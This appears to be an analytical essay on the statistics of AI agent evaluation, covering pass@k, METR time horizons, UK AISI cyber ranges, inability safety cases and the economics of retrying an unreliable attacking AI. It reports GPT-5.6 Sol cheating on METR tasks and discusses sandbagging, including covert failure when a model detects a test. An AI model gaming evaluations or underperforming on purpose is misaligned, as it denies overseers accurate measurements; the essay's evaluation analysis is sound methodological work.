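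The first fraction is zero if fewer than k runs failed, and the second is zero if fewer than k succeeded. If three of ten runs succeed, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Substituting 0.3 into the simple formula gives 83%. For pass^2, three of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 6.7%, compared with 9% from the simple formula.

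Neither estimator works when k is larger than n. With ten runs, pass@100 can't be estimated directly, so any reported figure is an extrapolation from an assumed success rate.

Some testers accept the bias on purpose. With 20 runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is either 100% or zero for each task, so a task with 19 successes counts the same as a task with none. Li and colleagues chose the substituted version, which gives that task 0.95^20, or 36%. Kimi-K3's pass^20 of 17.6% was calculated this way. Its strict figure, the share of tasks completed on all 20 runs, is 13.4% (68 of 507). For Qwen3.8-27B, the strict figure is 7.5% and the substituted one is 10.9%. Claude Opus 5's 47.5% exactly matches its strict count of 241 tasks. Its results were mixed on another 160 tasks, which would have raised a substituted estimate, so its figure may come from a different formula than the rest. The strict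 counts are therefore safer for comparing the models.

### How an average misleads

The three imaginary systems below all have an average success rate of 50%, but retrying would help them to very different degrees.

| Success rates on individual tasks | pass@10 | pass^10 | Chance that a second run succeeds after a first has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every task | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 91% | 9% | 33% |
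| 1 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In the top row, the system has a 50% chance of succeeding each time it tries a task, so repeated attempts almost always produce a success. In the bottom row, the system always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Ten runs therefore achieve no more than one, but an employer who knew which tasks the system could do might rely on it completely for those.

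The last column shows why attempts on an unfamiliar task are correlated even when the runs are independent. An attacker facing a new network doesn't know its success rate, and each failure is evidence that the network is one of the hard ones. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of success on the next run falls from 1 in 2 at the start to 1 in 11 after nine failures. This is why retrying helped DeepSWE-preview less than the simple formula predicted.

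Real models differ in just this way. The counts below come from Li and colleagues, with 20 runs on each of the 507 tasks.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks never completed | Tasks sometimes completed | Tasks always completed | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 | 91.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 | 71.0% |
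| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 | 93.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but Astra's results varied between attempts on only a quarter of the tasks, while Kimi-K3's varied on four fifths. Of the 18 models tested, Astra ranks fifth by average success rate, second by pass^20 and eleventh by pass@20. Claude Opus 5 ranks first on the first two measures and ninth on the third. Its lead over Astra in average success rate is larger than the uncertainty, but their uncertainty intervals on pass^20 are almost the same.

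Of the four systems, Kimi-K3 would be the most useful to an attacker and the least useful to a business. Astra may still be able to complete some of the tasks it failed all 20 times, because 20 failures in a row are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 14%. The benchmark is also limited because each task accepts only one final database state and the simulated customer is always cooperative.

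Training can improve some measures of success while leaving others almost unchanged. The hierarchical framework compares Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on similar workflows. Its average success rate rose from about 52% to 61%, and its estimated pass^20 also rose. Its pass@20 hardly changed, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already do sometimes. An attacker with 20 retries would therefore gain little from it, though a business would notice the improvement.

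Averages can also hide a consistent failure. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on industrial data analyses with checks along the way, where the right decision after a failed check is to stop or change course. Thirteen models made the right decision 92% of the time when the data were sound and 19% of the time when they weren't. A test set with equal numbers of both cases would give an average of about 55%. Many of the wrong decisions came after the agent had correctly calculated that the check had failed, so more runs would mostly repeat the mistake.

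Retries can likewise fail because of a shared cause. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, planted four everyday hazards in simulated apps, including a third party's message asking for a change to the task and an error that left it unclear whether a payment had gone through. For 12 of the 13 models that made four attempts, the best of four runs with all the hazards was worse than a single run without them. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 44% in the best of four runs with the hazards and 93% in a single run without them. Each retry met the same hazards, so the failures tended to recur. If a defended network makes an agent fail at the same point each time, a success rate measured on an undefended copy will greatly exaggerate the benefit of trying again.

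### Noise between runs and noise between tasks

Most published scores come from one run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much such scores vary by combining three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, then running each of the twelve combinations ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 task runs. For a given combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. A two-point improvement based on one run per task may therefore be due entirely to chance.

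A small difference between runs can determine whether the system succeeds. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on one of the tasks, at temperature zero, produced identical text for the first 93 tokens. The first run then set out to search for a particular piece of code, while the second set out to check the source more generally, and only the second solved the task.

The number of passes needed to detect a real difference d between two agents, when scores vary from pass to pass with standard deviation σ, is approximately

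n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. At the typical σ of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, each agent needs one pass to detect a ten-point difference, nine to detect a two-point difference, and 36 to detect a one-point difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of passes needed, which is why claims of small improvements rarely have adequate evidence.

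This calculation covers only the randomness of the runs on those 500 tasks. Anyone who wants to know how an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind has a further source of error, because a different selection might have been easier or harder. The hierarchical framework separates the two. With M tasks and n runs on each, the variance of the average score is

(τ² + v/n) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and v is the average of p(1 − p), the randomness within a task. More runs shrink only the second term. More tasks shrink both.

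The framework illustrates the formula with simulated data for 20 tasks, each run 20 times. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct calculation gives 7.3 points. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 34% to 63%, instead of 43% to 53%. Even infinitely many runs of each task would leave a standard error of about 6.5 points, because the simulated tasks differed so widely.

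The right way to calculate the error therefore depends on the question. A company that tests an attack on an exact copy of its own network only needs to know about that network, so it can get a precise enough answer by doing more runs. A government that wants to know how often the same system would break into company networks in general would learn less from 1,000 runs on one network than from ten runs on each of 100 networks. Those 100 networks would also have to resemble the ones it is worried about. The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample from the population of interest, but benchmark designers seldom choose tasks that way.

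### METR's time horizons

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, uses task length to turn success rates into a more intuitive unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), for which it timed skilled people on a mixture of software and research tasks. The paper put the horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

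Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. Each model makes about eight runs of each task, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The o3 figure doesn't mean that the model worked for 110 minutes, or that it could do any 110-minute job half the time. A 50% rate at that length could also come from a model that always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others.

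The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives a horizon of h divided by 4^(1/b). If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the gap widens quickly as the curve flattens. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at the 50% level and 27 minutes at the 80% level, almost eleven times shorter. The curve was flat because the model did unusually well on long tasks while still failing some short ones. Extending the curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, which is absurd for a working programming agent and shows how unreliable the fit is so far from the middle.

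The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler explanation of the decline in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time that the task represents. This is a constant hazard, the pattern that radioactive atoms follow when they decay, and it gives

probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

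In the model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so a 50% chance becomes 25% after one doubling and about 6% after two. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. A system that can do one-hour tasks half the time could therefore do 19-minute tasks 80% of the time, but it could reach 99% only on tasks shorter than a minute.

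Ord's model helps explain why long tasks are hard for an agent that rarely errs on any one step. But it assumes that every mistake causes the task to fail, and agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. It also assumes that the risk of failure is spread evenly across the task, whereas an attack on a network may depend on one difficult step that takes an expert ten minutes. The model predicts a threefold gap between the two horizons, which is much smaller than the gap for Claude Opus 4.5.

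Variation between tasks may explain part of that discrepancy. An agent might have a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, with each half following Ord's model exactly. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon would be about 72 minutes and its 80% horizon about 14 minutes, a fivefold gap. The harder tasks lower the average success rate at short durations, while the easier ones keep it up at long durations. A curve fitted to many different tasks can therefore be a poor guide to how an agent's risk of failure changes during any one of them.

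Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so increasing a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a slight change in success rate can also move a horizon a long way, which is a reason for caution about 80% horizons in that range.

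Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about language models, objects to the 50% bar. He argues that few employers would say someone can do a job if they botch it half the time, so a chart drawn at 50% makes AI systems look closer to replacing people than they are. METR defends the bar mainly on statistical grounds. Results in the middle of the curve depend least on a few odd tasks. Showing a 99% success rate, by contrast, takes about 300 runs without a failure, by the rule of three, and a test suite with 2% faulty tasks could never show it. METR also publishes the 80% horizon for readers who want a stricter standard.

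Marcus is right about the manager's question, and the 80% level isn't enough to answer it either, because few firms would accept one bad payment batch in five. A 50% success rate is already high for an attacker who can retry. The 50% horizon is a reasonable way to compare models over time, as long as nobody mistakes it for the length of task that a model can be trusted with.

### How scoring changes the horizon

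The horizon also depends on what the tester counts as success, sometimes more than on anything else. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new task suite and new software, and the results generally stayed within the earlier confidence intervals. Five months later, it had far more trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because it detected cheating in a larger share of runs than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the cheating as breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes, which METR normally scores as failure.

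| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. Discarding the doubtful runs isn't neutral, because they weren't a random sample. R&D World reports that discarding them removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and the upper end of the interval was then nearly 900 times the lower end. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication, though that doesn't explain the spread.

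How to score a run in which the system cheats depends on what the test is for. If an employer wants a program and the agent finds the answer key instead of writing one, the employer gets no program and the run is a failure. If the test is whether a system can break into a server, a forbidden route may count as a success, because a real attacker wouldn't follow the tester's rules. Altering the scoring software to record a break-in that never happened is a failure whatever the test is for, although it may be evidence of a different capability. Testers can distinguish these cases only if they define them before the runs and publish the result under each scoring rule.

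Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the full title that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR's staff considered none of the new evaluations the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

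Work inside companies may be harder still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI has released about its own use of AI. He finds that the 80% horizon on real tasks at the company grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. He attributes the gap to testing on tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which are tidier than most work. The comparison covers only four months at one company, and OpenAI's measure differs from METR's, so it doesn't show that METR's figures are wrong for METR's own tasks, but it is evidence against applying them to messier work. Many cyberattacks are closer to METR's tasks, because an attacker can usually check whether a break-in has worked.

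## Judging what failed tests rule out

One confirmed break-in shows that an AI system can break in under the test conditions. The claim that it can't break in is much harder to support, because a tester can try only a few of the prompts, tools, budgets and retries that someone might use later. Failed attempts set an upper limit on the success rate, but only for the model version, scaffold and token budget that the tester used.

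The difficulty of the test also matters, because easy tests are better for ruling a capability out and hard tests are better for confirming one. A system that can't break into a badly defended network is unlikely to break into a well-defended one, but a system that can may still fail against stronger defences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built both easy and hard cyber ranges.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

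AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the range The Last Ones as a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. Its builders planted weaknesses that form a 32-step attack chain, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. They estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the whole chain. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test breaking in from outside. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

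AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the token limit, and AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview.

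| Model | The Last Ones: full completions | The Last Ones: mean steps | Cooling Tower: full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | none |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | not given | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given | none |

AISI cites the newer checkpoint as evidence that capability can jump without a new model release, but the counts alone only weakly support that. Three successes in ten attempts and six in ten are too close to tell two models apart. The change on Cooling Tower isn't conclusive either. If the April version made ten attempts there, two equally good versions would differ by at least this much in about 21% of such comparisons. The April version may already have been able to complete Cooling Tower occasionally.

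AISI had warned against treating the model's April failures as a sign that it was weak at industrial attacks. The model got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, so its failures were poor evidence about its ability in the industrial sections.

Neither range has active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. These conditions make success less impressive but consistent failure more informative, since a model that can't cross an undefended network is unlikely to cross a defended one.

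### A harder range

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger defences and no planted route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate domains for a fictional company's offices, administrators and researchers. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and the machines run protective software. The model starts without login details and has to recover the research domain's main administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

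On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that ran to completion, with a twelfth cut short by an infrastructure fault (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of 12 imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

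Successes also have to be judged against the network as it actually was, and Zero Energy differed slightly from AISI's design. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the range, so they could reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and nobody was watching for intruders. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided.

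GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy rule out very little. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. A model that never solves it could still break into many of those networks.

### How the token budget limits a negative result

A run can fail because the model doesn't know what to do next or because it has used up its tokens, and a pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish the two. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Suppose a tester had limited runs to 10 million tokens and seen 10,000 failures in a row. The upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.03%. That bound would be correct for 10-million-token runs, but it would be badly misleading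 about a model that succeeds in 30% of runs with 100 million tokens.

The effect also appears on shorter tasks that test one skill at a time. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. Ten runs would all fail about 60% of the time at the smaller budget, but only 3% of the time at the larger one.

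On some tasks, many short runs can't replace one long run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared a single long run with several shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget helped most on questions that a model answers from its own knowledge and least on tasks in which an agent changes files or programs as it goes. A network attack is of the second type, since each new run has to repeat the steps the last one completed before it can go further. On AISI's evidence, none of ten runs of 10 million tokens would complete The Last Ones, though together they would use as many tokens as one run of 100 million.

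The token limit also affects how fast models appear to be improving. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened AISI's estimate of the leading models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about two hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

More tokens eventually stop helping. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that performance levelled off at some budget for models from every release period, though the useful maximum grew over time. Failures are much better evidence of what a model can't do once its performance has levelled off, because a score that is still rising at the token limit is only a lower bound. According to The Decoder's *New Claude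 Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI's chart shows GPT-4o levelling off early on The Last Ones, so extra tokens alone probably wouldn't have let it succeed. McFadyen and colleagues add that time limits, caps on the number of turns and poor handling of long transcripts can also make performance level off, so a tester has to rule those out before attributing the plateau to the model.

### The rest of the elicitation gap

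An elicitation gap is the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what a determined user could get from it. Its causes include the test's budget, scaffold and tools. AISI uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. McFadyen and colleagues likewise describe their methods as a lower bound on what a tester could elicit.

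Tests by the security company XBOW, reported by The Decoder, show how much a model's performance depends on the tools it is given. XBOW gave Mythos Preview benchmark tasks with and without source code, and with and without a running copy of the program. Taking away the running copy hurt performance more than taking away the code, even when the flaw lay entirely in the code. A tester who supplied only source code would have recorded failures that an attacker who ran the program on a test server could avoid. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, the consultancy Booz Allen ranked models by the threat they posed, but the ranking disappeared when the firm added an inexpensive piece of software around them.

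### What partial credit adds

Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on The Last Ones if only completed attacks count, the same as a model that never gets past the first step. But it completed 16 steps on average, about half the total. Counting completed steps can warn defenders that a model is getting close before its first success, and it gives more information from each expensive run.

The average number of steps can still be misleading. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across its ten runs in April, 96 of them in the three runs it finished. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the gap between the two models' averages comes from the three runs in which Mythos Preview got past whatever usually stopped it. A different model could average 16 steps by completing half its runs and failing immediately in the rest. That model would be far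 more dangerous than one that always stops at step 16, because an attacker could retry until a run succeeded.

Completing half the steps also doesn't mean overcoming half the difficulty. If each step carried the same risk of ending the attack, as in Ord's half-life model, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95.3% per step. That would give each run about a 22% chance of completing all 32 steps, so we would expect Opus 4.6 to complete about two runs in ten. It completed none, which would happen about 9% of the time at that rate. Ten runs are too few to establish whether the risk is the same at every step, but a few hard steps that stop most runs would explain the result better.

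Step counts also don't show why a model stalled. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI says the counts can't show whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. This matters because an attacker could get past a missing skill by doing one step by hand, whereas a model that loses track of its plan needs help throughout. A tester can investigate by starting new runs with step 12 already done. If the model then gets much further, step 12 was the obstacle.

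### Arguing that a system can't do harm

Developers sometimes use failed tests as evidence that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024, AISI published a template for one type, the "inability" argument, to show that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

The argument starts from a claim specific enough to test, for example that a person without expert knowledge couldn't use the model to get from an employee's laptop to the customer records. Since the developer can't try this on other companies' networks, it chooses proxy tasks that any system capable of the real attack should also be able to do. If the model fails them, it presumably can't carry out the attack. The developer then has to show that its testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could, with safeguards off and comparable tools, budget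 and number of attempts. The model should also fail tasks well below the dangerous level, to leave a safety margin in case the testers missed something.

AISI's figures suggest that a developer who tests with 2.5 million tokens would need a sevenfold margin in task length just to cover the difference between two hours and 14 hours. An average of 16 steps out of 32 leaves hardly any margin, while an average of two would leave a good deal.

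A failed proxy test can rule out an attack only if the proxy is no harder than the attack. In Booz Allen's tests, nine leading models scored near the maximum at finding a deliberately planted flaw, but all nine scored zero at finding a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. A developer who used only the second task could wrongly argue that none of the models could find flaws. Attackers don't need the hardest flaws if easier ones are available. If the developer's claim also covers help to a human attacker, the proxies must measure that help, which AISI's Zero Energy runs didn't do.

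A model may also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The obvious form is refusal. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals. In Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a related model tuned for cyber work did the same task. Covert sandbagging would be harder to detect, because the transcript would look like a genuine attempt that failed. If a model had learned to fail whenever its surroundings looked like a test, the tester would learn no more from 10,000 runs than from ten.

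Unexpected failures on easy tasks are only a weak sign of sandbagging, because progress is uneven anyway. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. It has also evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Evaluators can also train the model briefly on similar tasks. A sudden jump in its scores would suggest that it already had the ability, though the training might have taught it something new.

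A sound argument that a model can't do something can go out of date. An argument about one checkpoint of Mythos Preview doesn't cover the next, and attackers can reuse an old model with a better scaffold or a larger budget as tokens get cheaper. A 100-million-token run on a range cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, and AISI estimates the same run would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The problem is worst for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, because anyone can download and retrain them and the developer can't withdraw them. A claim that such a model can't do something has to allow for every improvement users might make after its release.

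### From ten failures to a claim of under 1%

Suppose a developer runs a new model ten times on The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens per run, and it never completes the range. The exact form of the rule of three gives 95% confidence that this version, with this scaffold and budget, completes the range in fewer than 26% of runs. A model with a true success rate of 30%, the rate seen for Mythos Preview in April, would fail all ten runs only 3% of the time, so the new model's rate is probably lower than that. But a model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten 35% of the time, so the test can't rule out a rate of 10%.

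To claim a rate below 1% with the same confidence, the developer needs 299 runs without a success.

| Successes observed | Runs needed to claim a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The developer has to choose the number of runs in advance. If it kept adding runs until the limit fell below 1%, it would have several chances to get a favourable result by luck, and the stated 95% confidence would be too high. At $85 a run, 299 runs cost about $25,000, which is little compared with the cost of developing a leading model. Time may be a greater obstacle than money. If each run took as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, 299 consecutive runs would take more than six months, so the developer would need many copies of the range to run them in parallel.

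All 299 failures would still be on a single network. If the model instead failed all ten runs on each of 30 ranges, chosen at random from the networks that matter, the developer could make the broader but looser claim, with 95% confidence, that the model can reliably break into fewer than about 10% of such networks.

Whether a rate below 1% is low enough for release depends on the developer's threshold and on how many attempts an attacker can make.

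## Estimating what an attacker can do with an unreliable system

A system that breaks into a network on 1% of its runs is almost useless to an attacker who gets one attempt, but very useful to one who gets 500. An unreliable system can therefore be powerful if each attempt takes little money or effort, the attacker has a verifier that recognises a success, and failures do the attacker little harm. It also helps enormously if many different targets will do. Where one of these conditions is missing, reliability matters, sometimes a great deal.

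### What a success costs

Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker always pays for one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, is then back at the start. If E is the expected number of attempts, E = 1 + (1 − p)E, so E = 1/p. The expected cost per success is therefore

c/p

AISI's long runs with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 each. At that price, a success costs $283 on average if the success rate is 30%, $8,500 if it is 1%, and $85,000 if it is 0.1%. A tenfold fall in the price of an attempt exactly offsets a tenfold lower success rate, so an unreliable system becomes more useful to an attacker whenever computing gets cheaper, even if the system never improves.

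These figures are averages, so an attacker may need more attempts. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average, but making 100 attempts gives only a 63% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes about 300.

If a success is worth V to the attacker, an attempt is worth making when p × V is greater than c. If a success is worth $100,000 and each attempt costs $85, any success rate above about one in 1,200 is profitable, although no employer would consider a system that unreliable.

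The calculation treats failures as free. In practice, a failed attack may cost the attacker some rented servers or accounts, because the defenders block them. There are (1 − p)/p failures for each success on average, so if each one costs f, the expected cost per success becomes

c/p + f(1 − p)/p

If f, the cost of a failed attempt, is $2,000, each success costs about $4,950 on average at a success rate of 30% and $206,500 at 1%. Computing accounts for only $8,500 of the $206,500, so an attacker after a $100,000 prize could expect to lose money with the 1% system even if the computing were free.

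### When a failure can end the campaign

A failure can also cost the attacker the target. Call a series of attempts on one target a campaign, and suppose that defenders detect each failed attempt with probability d and shut the attacker out when they do. Let S be the chance that the campaign eventually succeeds. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails unnoticed with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker then has the same chance as at the beginning:

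S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Success rate per attempt (p) | d = 0.01 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.8 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84% | 21% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 98% | 68% | 35% | 30% |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | 98% | 92% | 90% |

Reliability makes little difference when defenders rarely notice failures. If the chance of noticing one (d) is 0.01, a system that works 5% of the time does nearly as well as one that works 90% of the time. If d is 0.8, the reliable system succeeds in 92% of its campaigns and the unreliable one in 6%.

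The formula is easier to remember in terms of odds. Retrying multiplies the odds of success by 1/d. A success rate of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19, and if defenders notice one failure in five, retrying raises the odds to 5 to 19, which is 21%. A campaign has an even chance of success when d equals p/(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. An unreliable system is therefore still dangerous to a particular target if its failures are noticed less often than it succeeds.

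Most tests measure p but not d. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs on The Last Ones, which had no active defenders. That result is consistent with a p anywhere from 7% to 65%. Over that range, a campaign's chance of success is between 26% and 90% if d is 0.2, and between 8% and 70% if d is 0.8. A company assessing its own exposure would learn as much from measuring d, how often its staff notice a failed intrusion, as from many more runs of the model.

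The formula also assumes that the chance of detection is the same after every failure. If it instead rises from 0.2 after the first failure to 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and finally 1, an attacker whose system succeeds in 5% of attempts wins 12% of campaigns instead of 21%. Defenders may also catch an intruder who has already got in, so p should be the chance that an attempt does the harm the attacker intends, such as copying the records, and not just the chance of getting in.

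An attacker who doesn't care which target they break into can accept a low chance of success against each one. If p is 0.05 and d is 0.8, a campaign fails 94% of the time, but separate campaigns against 100 similar companies would produce about six break-ins. Moving to a new target after each detection doesn't raise the computing cost per success, which is still c/p. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts highly opportunistic attacks that exploit years of underinvestment in security. Neglected systems probably have a higher p and a lower d, both of which help an unreliable attacker.

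This advantage depends on the targets responding separately. If the first company to detect the attack warned the other 99 and all of them could block it, the attacker would have only about a 6% chance of breaking into any of them. Real warnings are slower and less complete, but the difference between six expected break-ins and a 6% chance of one is a strong reason for companies to share warnings.

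### Targets that stay out of reach

Retrying helps only if p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is above zero. An average success rate of 5% across many networks doesn't show whether p is zero on some of them, because different sets of success rates can produce the same average.

| How the average of 5% arises | No detection | d = 0.2 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every network | 100% | 21% | 6% |
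| 10% on half the networks, 0 on the rest | 50% | 18% | 6% |
| Success every time on one network in 20, never on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The percentages are the chance that an attacker with unlimited attempts wins a campaign against a randomly chosen network. Assuming that attempts are independent causes the largest error when nobody is monitoring the network, because the attacker can keep retrying indefinitely. When defenders catch most failures, the campaign rarely lasts long enough for the assumption to matter.

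For an attacker who wants one particular hospital's records, success depends on whether that hospital's network is vulnerable. An attacker who will take any hospital's records can try each hospital once and move on, and will pay 20c per success in all three rows. Moving on also makes sense after repeated failures. In the middle row, 20 unnoticed failures cut the chance of success on the next attempt from 5% to about 1%.

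Sometimes p is zero for short runs but not for longer ones, as on The Last Ones. The attacker then gains by paying for longer runs instead of more short ones.

### False successes

So far, the attacker has known at once whether an attempt worked. A less accurate verifier limits what repetition can achieve. Suppose it passes every real success but also passes a share f of the failures, and the attacker retries until something passes. The chance that the result is real is

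p / (p + (1 − p)f)

This is the detection formula with f in place of d, because a false pass ends the search just as a detected failure ends a campaign. If p is 0.05 and the verifier passes one failure in five, only 21% of accepted results are real successes, however many times the attacker retries.

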